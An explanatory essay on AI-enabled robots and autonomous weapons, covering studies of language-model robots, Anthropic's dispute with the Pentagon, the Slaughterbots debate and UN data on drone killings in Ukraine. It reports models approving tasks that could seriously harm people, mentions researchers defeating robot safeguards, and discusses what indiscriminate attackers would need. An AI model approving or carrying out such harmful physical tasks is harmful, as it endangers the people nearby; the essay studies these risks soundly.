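Older models rarely refused dangerous tasks. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested several systems in a simulated home on 750 household tasks, some harmless and others dangerous to people or property. Even the most cautious system refused only about 10 percent of the hazardous tasks that were described in detail. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether various tasks were acceptable for a robot. Every model approved at least one task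 that could seriously harm someone, and most approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane.

These results don't show that nine out of ten violent orders would succeed, because many of the household hazards would ruin an appliance rather than injure anyone, and no real robot moved in either study. The models are at least two generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, which may refuse more often. Researchers have also defeated the safeguards of language-model robots in tests.

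Refusing harmful orders would not be enough to make a robot safe. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. A robot told to put a pan on the table might pour hot oil over a child it hadn't detected, and a filter that checks only the text would allow the instruction. Feng and colleagues therefore want separate safeguards, some of them in the hardware, that block dangerous movements regardless of the language model's output.

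Engineers already use such limits on robots that work beside people. An international standard specifies how much force and pressure different parts of the body can take, and designers can keep a robot's arm too slow and weak to exceed them. The danger from a moving machine also depends on its energy:

E = ½ × mass × speed²

A 15-kilogram robot dog running at 3 metres a second has about 68 joules of kinetic energy. It could knock someone over but would be unlikely to kill a healthy adult by running into them, even if the language model steered it badly or followed a violent order. A two-tonne car at 50 kilometres an hour could easily kill, since it has about 193,000 joules, nearly 3,000 times as much.

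A weak robot can still be dangerous, for example by handing someone the wrong pills or tripping an old man at the top of the stairs. In these cases, whether the model interprets the situation correctly matters more than the robot's strength.

Current models also have trouble controlling a machine in an unfamiliar place. Anthropic and Andon Labs tested 15 models on programming a small drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs split the job into five parts: mapping the office, working out where the drone was, flying between rooms, recognising the person from a photograph and following them. It compared the models with programs its staff had written with the help of AI coding tools.

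The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat those programs on four of the five parts in at least one of ten attempts, but on only three parts on average. On the real drone, it followed the person more closely than the staff's program did. But it mapped the office badly and flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

Andon Labs tested a slow-moving drone in one office with only a few people in it, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do in a crowded street. It also didn't test whether a model would agree to hurt anyone. However, the models did best at recognising a chosen person and following them, which could be useful for surveillance or an attack. Mapping was the only part where no model had matched the staff, so the whole task may become possible quite suddenly once a model does.

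### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some people were using Claude to develop weapons without permission. Meanwhile, in January 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded "unrestricted use" of Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

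Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei (2026) wrote that today's best models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to such weapons in principle, and said they might prove critical to national defence. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. By then the department had sent new contract wording, but Anthropic thought it made almost no progress on either limit, according to Fortune (2026).

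The government mostly argued about who should decide. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the department, not to a technology company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. An appeals court later ruled for him and described the concern as "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", which could make an important operation fail.

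The government's position is more reasonable than it may sound. Even under a contract that allows any lawful use, the Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons, so Claude would not necessarily be allowed to fire one. Anthropic's limit is also broad, because Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and attack targets with no human in the loop. This would include a ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself. A language model would be far too slow for that job, but the military might not want a supplier to rule out every such use in advance.

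None of this shows that the models are reliable enough, and at a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges worried that they were not. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Gregory Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They saw this as a reason to let the department treat Claude as a security risk, but it is at least as good a reason not to let Claude choose whom to kill.

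Amodei was probably right about reliability, although neither side seems to have published a test in which Claude chose targets. Anthropic's guidance tests give him only weak support, because they came from his own company and tested software writing. His claim is compatible with the company's warnings about the Russian swarm, because a model could be too unreliable for an army that is accountable for its mistakes and still be useful to someone who doesn't mind hitting the wrong person.

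The department punished Anthropic for refusing. On 27 February, Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company. The department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. ABC News reported the ruling in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Katsas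 wrote the majority opinion, which found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the ruling will only settle whether the department was allowed to blacklist it. The department could still buy from companies that accept its terms, and it has already moved much of Claude's work to their models.

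## Slaughterbots and the argument that indiscriminate harm is easier

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models make too many mistakes. Those mistakes matter little to an attacker who doesn't care who dies, and campaigners have worried about such attackers for years. Their best-known warning is *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes released in November 2017. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on such weapons, paid for it.

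### The film and the fear behind it

In the film, the head of an arms company shows an audience a drone that fits in his hand. It recognises faces, dodges attempts to catch it and blows open a dummy's head. Unknown attackers later use such drones to murder members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. The drones are computer animation, but Stuart Russell, who came up with the idea for the film, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology that many AI researchers thought the sales pitch was real. But at the UN talks in Geneva where the film was first shown, the Russian ambassador told Russell that such weapons couldn't exist for another 25 or 30 years.

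Russell worried that a few people could use autonomous weapons to kill a great many others. Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same work on more computers, and he thought killing could grow in the same way once no person had to supervise each attack. He wanted to correct the misunderstanding that he feared the weapons would take over the world like Skynet, the rebellious computer network in the *Terminator* films. In an interview with Crowder (2017), he said that a senior Pentagon official had assured him there was no risk of that.

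Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, had made the same point by comparing autonomous weapons with rifles. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a lot of people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need practically a whole country to support them. A million autonomous weapons would need "just a few people to acquire and program them".

He told Crowder that building the film's drones would take good engineering but no research breakthroughs. He guessed that a wartime crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, could mass-produce them in less than two years. Nine years later, nobody is known to have used a swarm like the one in the film, but his forecast remains untested because no government seems to have run such a programme. The ambassador's forecast looks worse because, if investigators interpreted the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia correctly,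 within nine years his own country was using drones that pick their own targets, although they were much bigger and cruder than the film's.

### The argument from intent

The film's makers worried about people who want to kill civilians, while much of the evidence that autonomous weapons are hard to build comes from people who want to avoid killing them. The argument from intent is that this difference matters a great deal:

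1. A lawful army needs a weapon that can tell soldiers from civilians, keep harm to bystanders in proportion to the military gain, and stop if someone calls off the attack. The army also wants the weapon to fail rarely, because a stray one may kill its own troops.
2. An attacker who wants to hurt people and doesn't care which people needs none of this.
3. That attacker can also accept many misses and can afford to lose the machine.
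4. So evidence that careful weapons are hard to build doesn't show that careless ones are.

Russell made the most important claim in this argument in 2016, when he wrote that obeying the laws of war takes judgements "considerably more difficult than the relatively simple tasks of locating and killing". He was partly answering Ron Arkin, a roboticist who thinks autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths. Russell replied that such weapons would protect civilians only if their users wanted them to, and he doubted that dictators and terrorists would always leave the "humanitarian setting" at 100 percent. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he similarly said that people who can build careful AI systems can also build careless ones for use against civilians.

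By 2022, he had come to think that campaigners had made a strategic mistake by focusing on accidental deaths. Better software could reduce those but would do nothing to prevent deliberate mass killing.

The argument is sound, but some people take it to prove more than it does. It removes one reason to think indiscriminate weapons are hard to build, but doesn't show that they are easy to build. Even an attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt needs a machine that moves, something on it that can kill, and a way to get it near people without being caught or blown up first. The ten drones near Bakhmut killed only two people, even by their maker's account. But a weapon can fail at its task and still be deadly. The drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently missed its target and killed three people.

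The film illustrates the argument poorly because its drones pick out particular people by their faces. Russell also worries about a swarm that kills every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or everyone in an ethnic or religious group. Attackers with these aims need software that tells people apart, although they may not mind if it often misidentifies someone. The argument applies best to an attacker who doesn't care who is killed.

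### Why it is so hard to pick out a combatant

A made-up example shows how much work an attacker saves by not discriminating. Suppose that a weapon's software looks at everyone in a town where 1 person in 1,000 is a combatant. It flags 95 percent of the combatants it sees, a figure that statisticians call its *sensitivity*. It correctly leaves alone 99 percent of everybody else, which is its *specificity*. In a town of 100,000 people, it would produce these results:

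| | Flagged as combatants | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 combatants | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 other people | 999 | 98,901 |

The share of flagged people who really are combatants is

95 / (95 + 999) = 0.087

or about 9 percent. If the weapon attacked everyone it flagged, it would attack more than ten civilians for each combatant.

Combatants are so rare that even a small error rate among civilians produces far more false alarms than there are combatants to find. For nine out of ten flagged people to be combatants, the software could wrongly flag only about 1 civilian in 9,500, instead of 1 in 100. Checking everyone twice would achieve this if the errors in the two checks were unrelated, but a farmer whose spade looks like a rifle in the first check will probably look much the same in the second.

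In a trench where nine out of ten people are soldiers, the same software would be right more than 99 percent of the time. A test on a battlefield with hardly any civilians is therefore a poor predictor of how a weapon would perform in a town.

A careful army will find it harder to avoid mistakes as it uses more drones. Zachary Kallenborn, who researches drone warfare, pointed out in his conversation with Russell that even a tiny error rate can produce many mistakes across 10,000 drones. If the drones share information, one drone's mistake can also spread to all the others.

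None of this matters to someone who is willing to attack all 100,000 people in the town. The software can't choose the wrong person, so it only has to tell people from things like dogs and lamp posts, and attacking a lamp post by mistake would only waste a machine.

### A car's mistakes and a weapon's mistakes

Russell told Crowder in 2017 that the AI for a slaughterbot was probably easier to make than the AI for a self-driving car, much as the LessWrong author later argued. He thought a slaughterbot would need to be only 90 percent reliable, and that "even 50 percent would be fine". In 2022, he wrote that a self-driving car can't make any mistakes, while a weapon that works 80 percent of the time is good enough by military standards. He added that an army could send three weapons instead of one if that wasn't enough.

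If each weapon has an 80 percent chance of working and the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one of three works is

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

or just over 99 percent. With weapons that work half the time, it is still 87.5 percent. But three copies of the same software tend to fail for the same reasons. If fog blinds one of them, it will probably blind the other two, and three drones may then do little better than one.

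A driverless car that went wrong on one trip in five would be useless, even if another car followed behind it, because the spare wouldn't help the passenger in the first car.

Still, the comparison is a little unfair because it mixes two kinds of failure. A weapon that misses its target is like a car that breaks down on the way to the shops. A weapon that kills a civilian is more like a car that causes a fatal crash, and a lawful army couldn't accept that in one of every five attacks. An 80 percent success rate may be enough for hitting targets, but it is far too low for choosing them. Russell's comparison therefore shows only that autonomous weapons may be easier to make than driverless cars if the weapons don't have to distinguish civilians from legitimate targets.

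Self-driving cars also get a lot of help. Roads have lanes and signs, other drivers try not to hit them, and a car can usually slow down and stop when its software can't interpret a scene. A weapon may face people who are trying to jam it or shoot it down. This makes an indiscriminate weapon harder to use against an army, but much less so against civilians who don't know that it's coming.

### Scharre's objections

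Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who wrote *Army of None*, called the film "very much science fiction" in a December 2017 article excerpted by CNAS (2017), the think tank where he worked. He agreed that people could build such drones. According to the passages quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he objected to four assumptions about what would happen next: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody would have an effective defence, that governments couldn't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks.

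Russell replied a month later with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces long extracts from their answer. They said factories were already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small American drone designed to kill people. They also mentioned a 2016 test in which three American fighter jets released 103 small unarmed drones that flew as a group.

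The war in Ukraine has since shown that governments will make small lethal drones in enormous numbers. *Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin from the UN's human rights monitors, reports that Ukraine's defence ministry bought 1.5 million first-person-view drones (small attack drones guided by video) in 2024. Scharre's objection still partly holds, because nearly all of these drones need a pilot and armies buy them mainly to fight other armies.

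Scharre wrote that the US government was already working on many ways to stop small drones, and that "something as simple as chicken wire" could stop the ones in the film. Russell had told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence against a large swarm. He and his co-authors compared the problem with the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. By their figures, British defences were no more than 1.5 percent effective after 40,000 bomber sorties, even though Britain had strong reasons to improve them.

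The example is selective, because British defences improved. By late summer 1944 they were destroying most of the flying bombs that Germany launched at London. Still, the Blitz shows that a country under heavy attack can go months without an effective defence. Short-range drones are still killing people near the front line in Ukraine. In June 2026, they killed 89 civilians there and injured 588, the worst month since the full-scale invasion, according to United Nations in Ukraine (2026). These figures don't include the drones that defenders stopped, so they don't measure how well the defences work. But they do show that chicken wire hasn't solved the problem, since it can protect a building but not the people who have to go outside.

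Scharre's point about supply has held up better. Russell and his co-authors replied that factories could probably make tiny autonomous drones more cheaply than AK-47 rifles. They added that Islamic State's 2015 budget, about $2 billion, would probably have bought millions of them "if they were available on the black market", which is far from certain. Two million drones at $1,000 each would also have used up the whole budget, leaving nothing for fighters or for running the cities the group held.

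Russell also thought that a treaty could keep autonomous weapons off the market in large quantities, even if a few people still made their own. He told Crowder that chemical weapons are easy to make, but that nobody mass-produces them because a treaty forbids it and chemical companies have to check who is placing large orders. Drones would be harder to control this way because armies, farmers and photographers all want them, whereas few people have a good reason to order tonnes of a nerve agent's ingredients. Ukraine's factories alone could make 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025.

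The two sides were closer than the titles of their articles suggest, and disagreed mainly about whether anyone outside a government could kill on a large scale. Scharre accepted that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology was "already too ubiquitous to stop". He wrote in his final reply, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018), that people can agree about what is technically feasible and still disagree about how politics and institutions will respond.

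### What armed groups have done with drones

Scharre (2018) mentioned two recent attacks in the same reply. An armed group had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and another had used three remote-controlled boats to attack a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. He expected more attacks of this kind, larger and more autonomous, but thought it unlikely that such groups would ever have enough drones to reasonably count as weapons of mass destruction.

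The attack in Syria also supports his point about defences. Russia's defence ministry said that its forces shot down seven of the drones and took control of the other six, and that nobody was hurt. A military air base has far better defences than a town, though, and the ministry had an obvious reason to report a success.

Later attacks have been deadlier. In August 2025, a drone attack on a police helicopter in Colombia killed 13 officers. But there seems to be no well-documented case in which an armed group killed anyone with a weapon that chose its own target.

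Russell had told Crowder that these groups have little reason to build one, so not having one doesn't show that they can't. Anyone with only a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots", since people still fly them better than software does. He thought autonomy would become necessary only with tens of thousands of drones, because there would be too few pilots. Jamming gives smaller groups a reason to want it sooner, because a drone that finds its own target doesn't need a radio link.

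People who want to kill at random also have simpler means. Scharre pointed out that terrorists already drive cars into crowds. In Nice in 2016, one man killed 86 people with a lorry, many more than all the autonomous drones in Ukraine are reported to have killed.

This is a strong objection to the idea that AI has made random killing possible, but AI could still make a difference. Someone who drives a lorry into a crowd usually dies or gets caught, which probably deters many people. In the film, nobody finds out who sent the drones. But a remotely piloted drone already gives its user some of this protection, so autonomy would matter most to an attacker who expected jamming or wanted to launch more drones than they could pilot.

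### Civilians killed by drones with pilots

The political theorist Alex Leveringhaus isn't convinced by Russell's argument that autonomous weapons pose a special problem. He responded to Russell's BBC Reith Lecture in the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, saying that any weapon "can be abused to kill individuals illegally and indiscriminately". He also doubted that small autonomous weapons were comparable to weapons of mass destruction or landmines.

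The UN's figures from Ukraine support him. *Deadly Drones* reports that UN monitors verified that short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. Toggweiler reports a UN count of at least 580 civilians killed by short-range drones in 2025. People flew most of these drones and could see their targets on live video.

The video often made it obvious that the targets were civilians. At least 83 of the 395 died outdoors on foot, bicycles or mopeds, and the monitors thought the pilots should have been able to recognise them as civilians. A 68-year-old man near Kherson got out of his car when he noticed a drone following him. He tugged at his grey hair to show he was old and put up his hands to show he was unarmed. The pilot dropped a munition on him, but he survived. Drones also attacked ambulances and emergency workers at least 29 times,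 although ambulances in Ukraine are clearly marked.

Danielle Bell, who heads the UN mission, told UN News (2025) that the findings strongly suggested a failure to distinguish civilians from military targets or, worse, a deliberate decision not to. The monitors watched more than 100 videos that pro-Russian channels posted. In some, the pilot seemed to attack the first moving vehicle that came into view. They couldn't review Ukrainian footage because none was public. Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89 percent of the casualties they verified, though that share may be somewhat too high because the UN has little access to the areas Russia occupies.

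About two thirds of the drone casualties were men, whereas the share for other weapons in the Kherson region was usually 50 to 55 percent. The monitors suspect that some pilots assume any man they see is a soldier, much as the Israeli officer B. checked only that the people on his list were male. Another possible reason is that more men than women go out when drones are around.

The bulletin concludes that better targeting made the drones more precise without making civilians any safer, although before this war it was reasonable to hope that a pilot with a good camera would spare them. A person is much better than current software at recognising a woman waiting for a bus, but that helps her only if the person cares. This is good evidence for the argument from intent, because the attackers could tell people apart and often didn't bother or didn't want to. It is also evidence that a human in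 the loop can be a very weak safeguard.

Leveringhaus is therefore right that indiscriminate killing doesn't depend on autonomy. His objection is weaker against Russell's main point, which is about how many people a small group could kill. Each of these attacks needed a pilot, so the number of pilots an army can train limits how many attacks it can carry out.

### Hurting someone and killing thousands

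Short-range drones don't yet kill on anything like the scale in the film. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, records 372 civilian deaths in October 2026. Short-range drones killed 68 of these people, missiles and long-range drones killed 177, and glide bombs dropped by aircraft killed 92. On 2 November, several bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha where people had gathered to collect aid. Ukrainian authorities put the death toll at 72 (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks*, 2026), which is more than the number of civilians killed by short-range drones in all of October.

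The film also assumes that one drone reliably kills one person. The UN monitors counted 237 attacks on cars and buses in which drones killed or injured civilians, and 99 people died in them. That is about 0.4 deaths per attack, even with pilots steering, and the count excludes attacks that hurt nobody. But most pilots in this war are targeting soldiers, and many civilians have left the front line, so we can't infer from these figures how many people a deliberate attack on a full city could kill. The figures do show some of what people already endure. In the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Bell said that many residents feel "hunted" when they shop for food or walk their dogs.

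Autonomous weapons don't need pilots, but somebody still has to obtain, store, transport and prepare each one. Autonomy therefore doesn't quite imply that a small number of people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of them, which Russell and his co-authors called a logical consequence of autonomy. If the work took half an hour per drone, 10,000 drones would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. An army has plenty of people to do this, and a factory could do some of it in advance. A small group would find it much harder, and the more people it brought in, the more likely it would be that somebody revealed the plan.

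The table compares what three kinds of user need from small autonomous weapons.

| Requirement | Lawful army | Attacker who wants to hurt anyone | Attacker who wants to kill thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell lawful targets from other people | Yes | No | No |
| Limit harm to bystanders | Yes | No | No |
| Be able to call off the attack | Yes | No | No |
| Have each weapon work almost every time | Preferably | No | No, with enough spares |
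| Do without a pilot for each weapon | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
| Obtain and move a huge number of weapons | Depends on the war | No | Yes |
| Keep killing after people start to defend themselves | Yes | No | Yes |

Someone who only wants to hurt a few people doesn't have to meet any of the requirements in the table, but doesn't need AI either. Someone who wants to kill thousands and doesn't care who they are can ignore the first four requirements but still has to meet the last three. AI helps with the need for pilots, but much less with supply and defences. Scharre emphasised those two obstacles, and they are just as hard for a murderer to overcome as for a lawful army.

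Governments could overcome those obstacles most easily, but they already have bombs that kill indiscriminately. Russell thinks a swarm would still tempt them because it could kill a chosen group of people and leave the city standing. That would require software that can tell the chosen group from everyone else, which an attacker who doesn't care who dies can do without.
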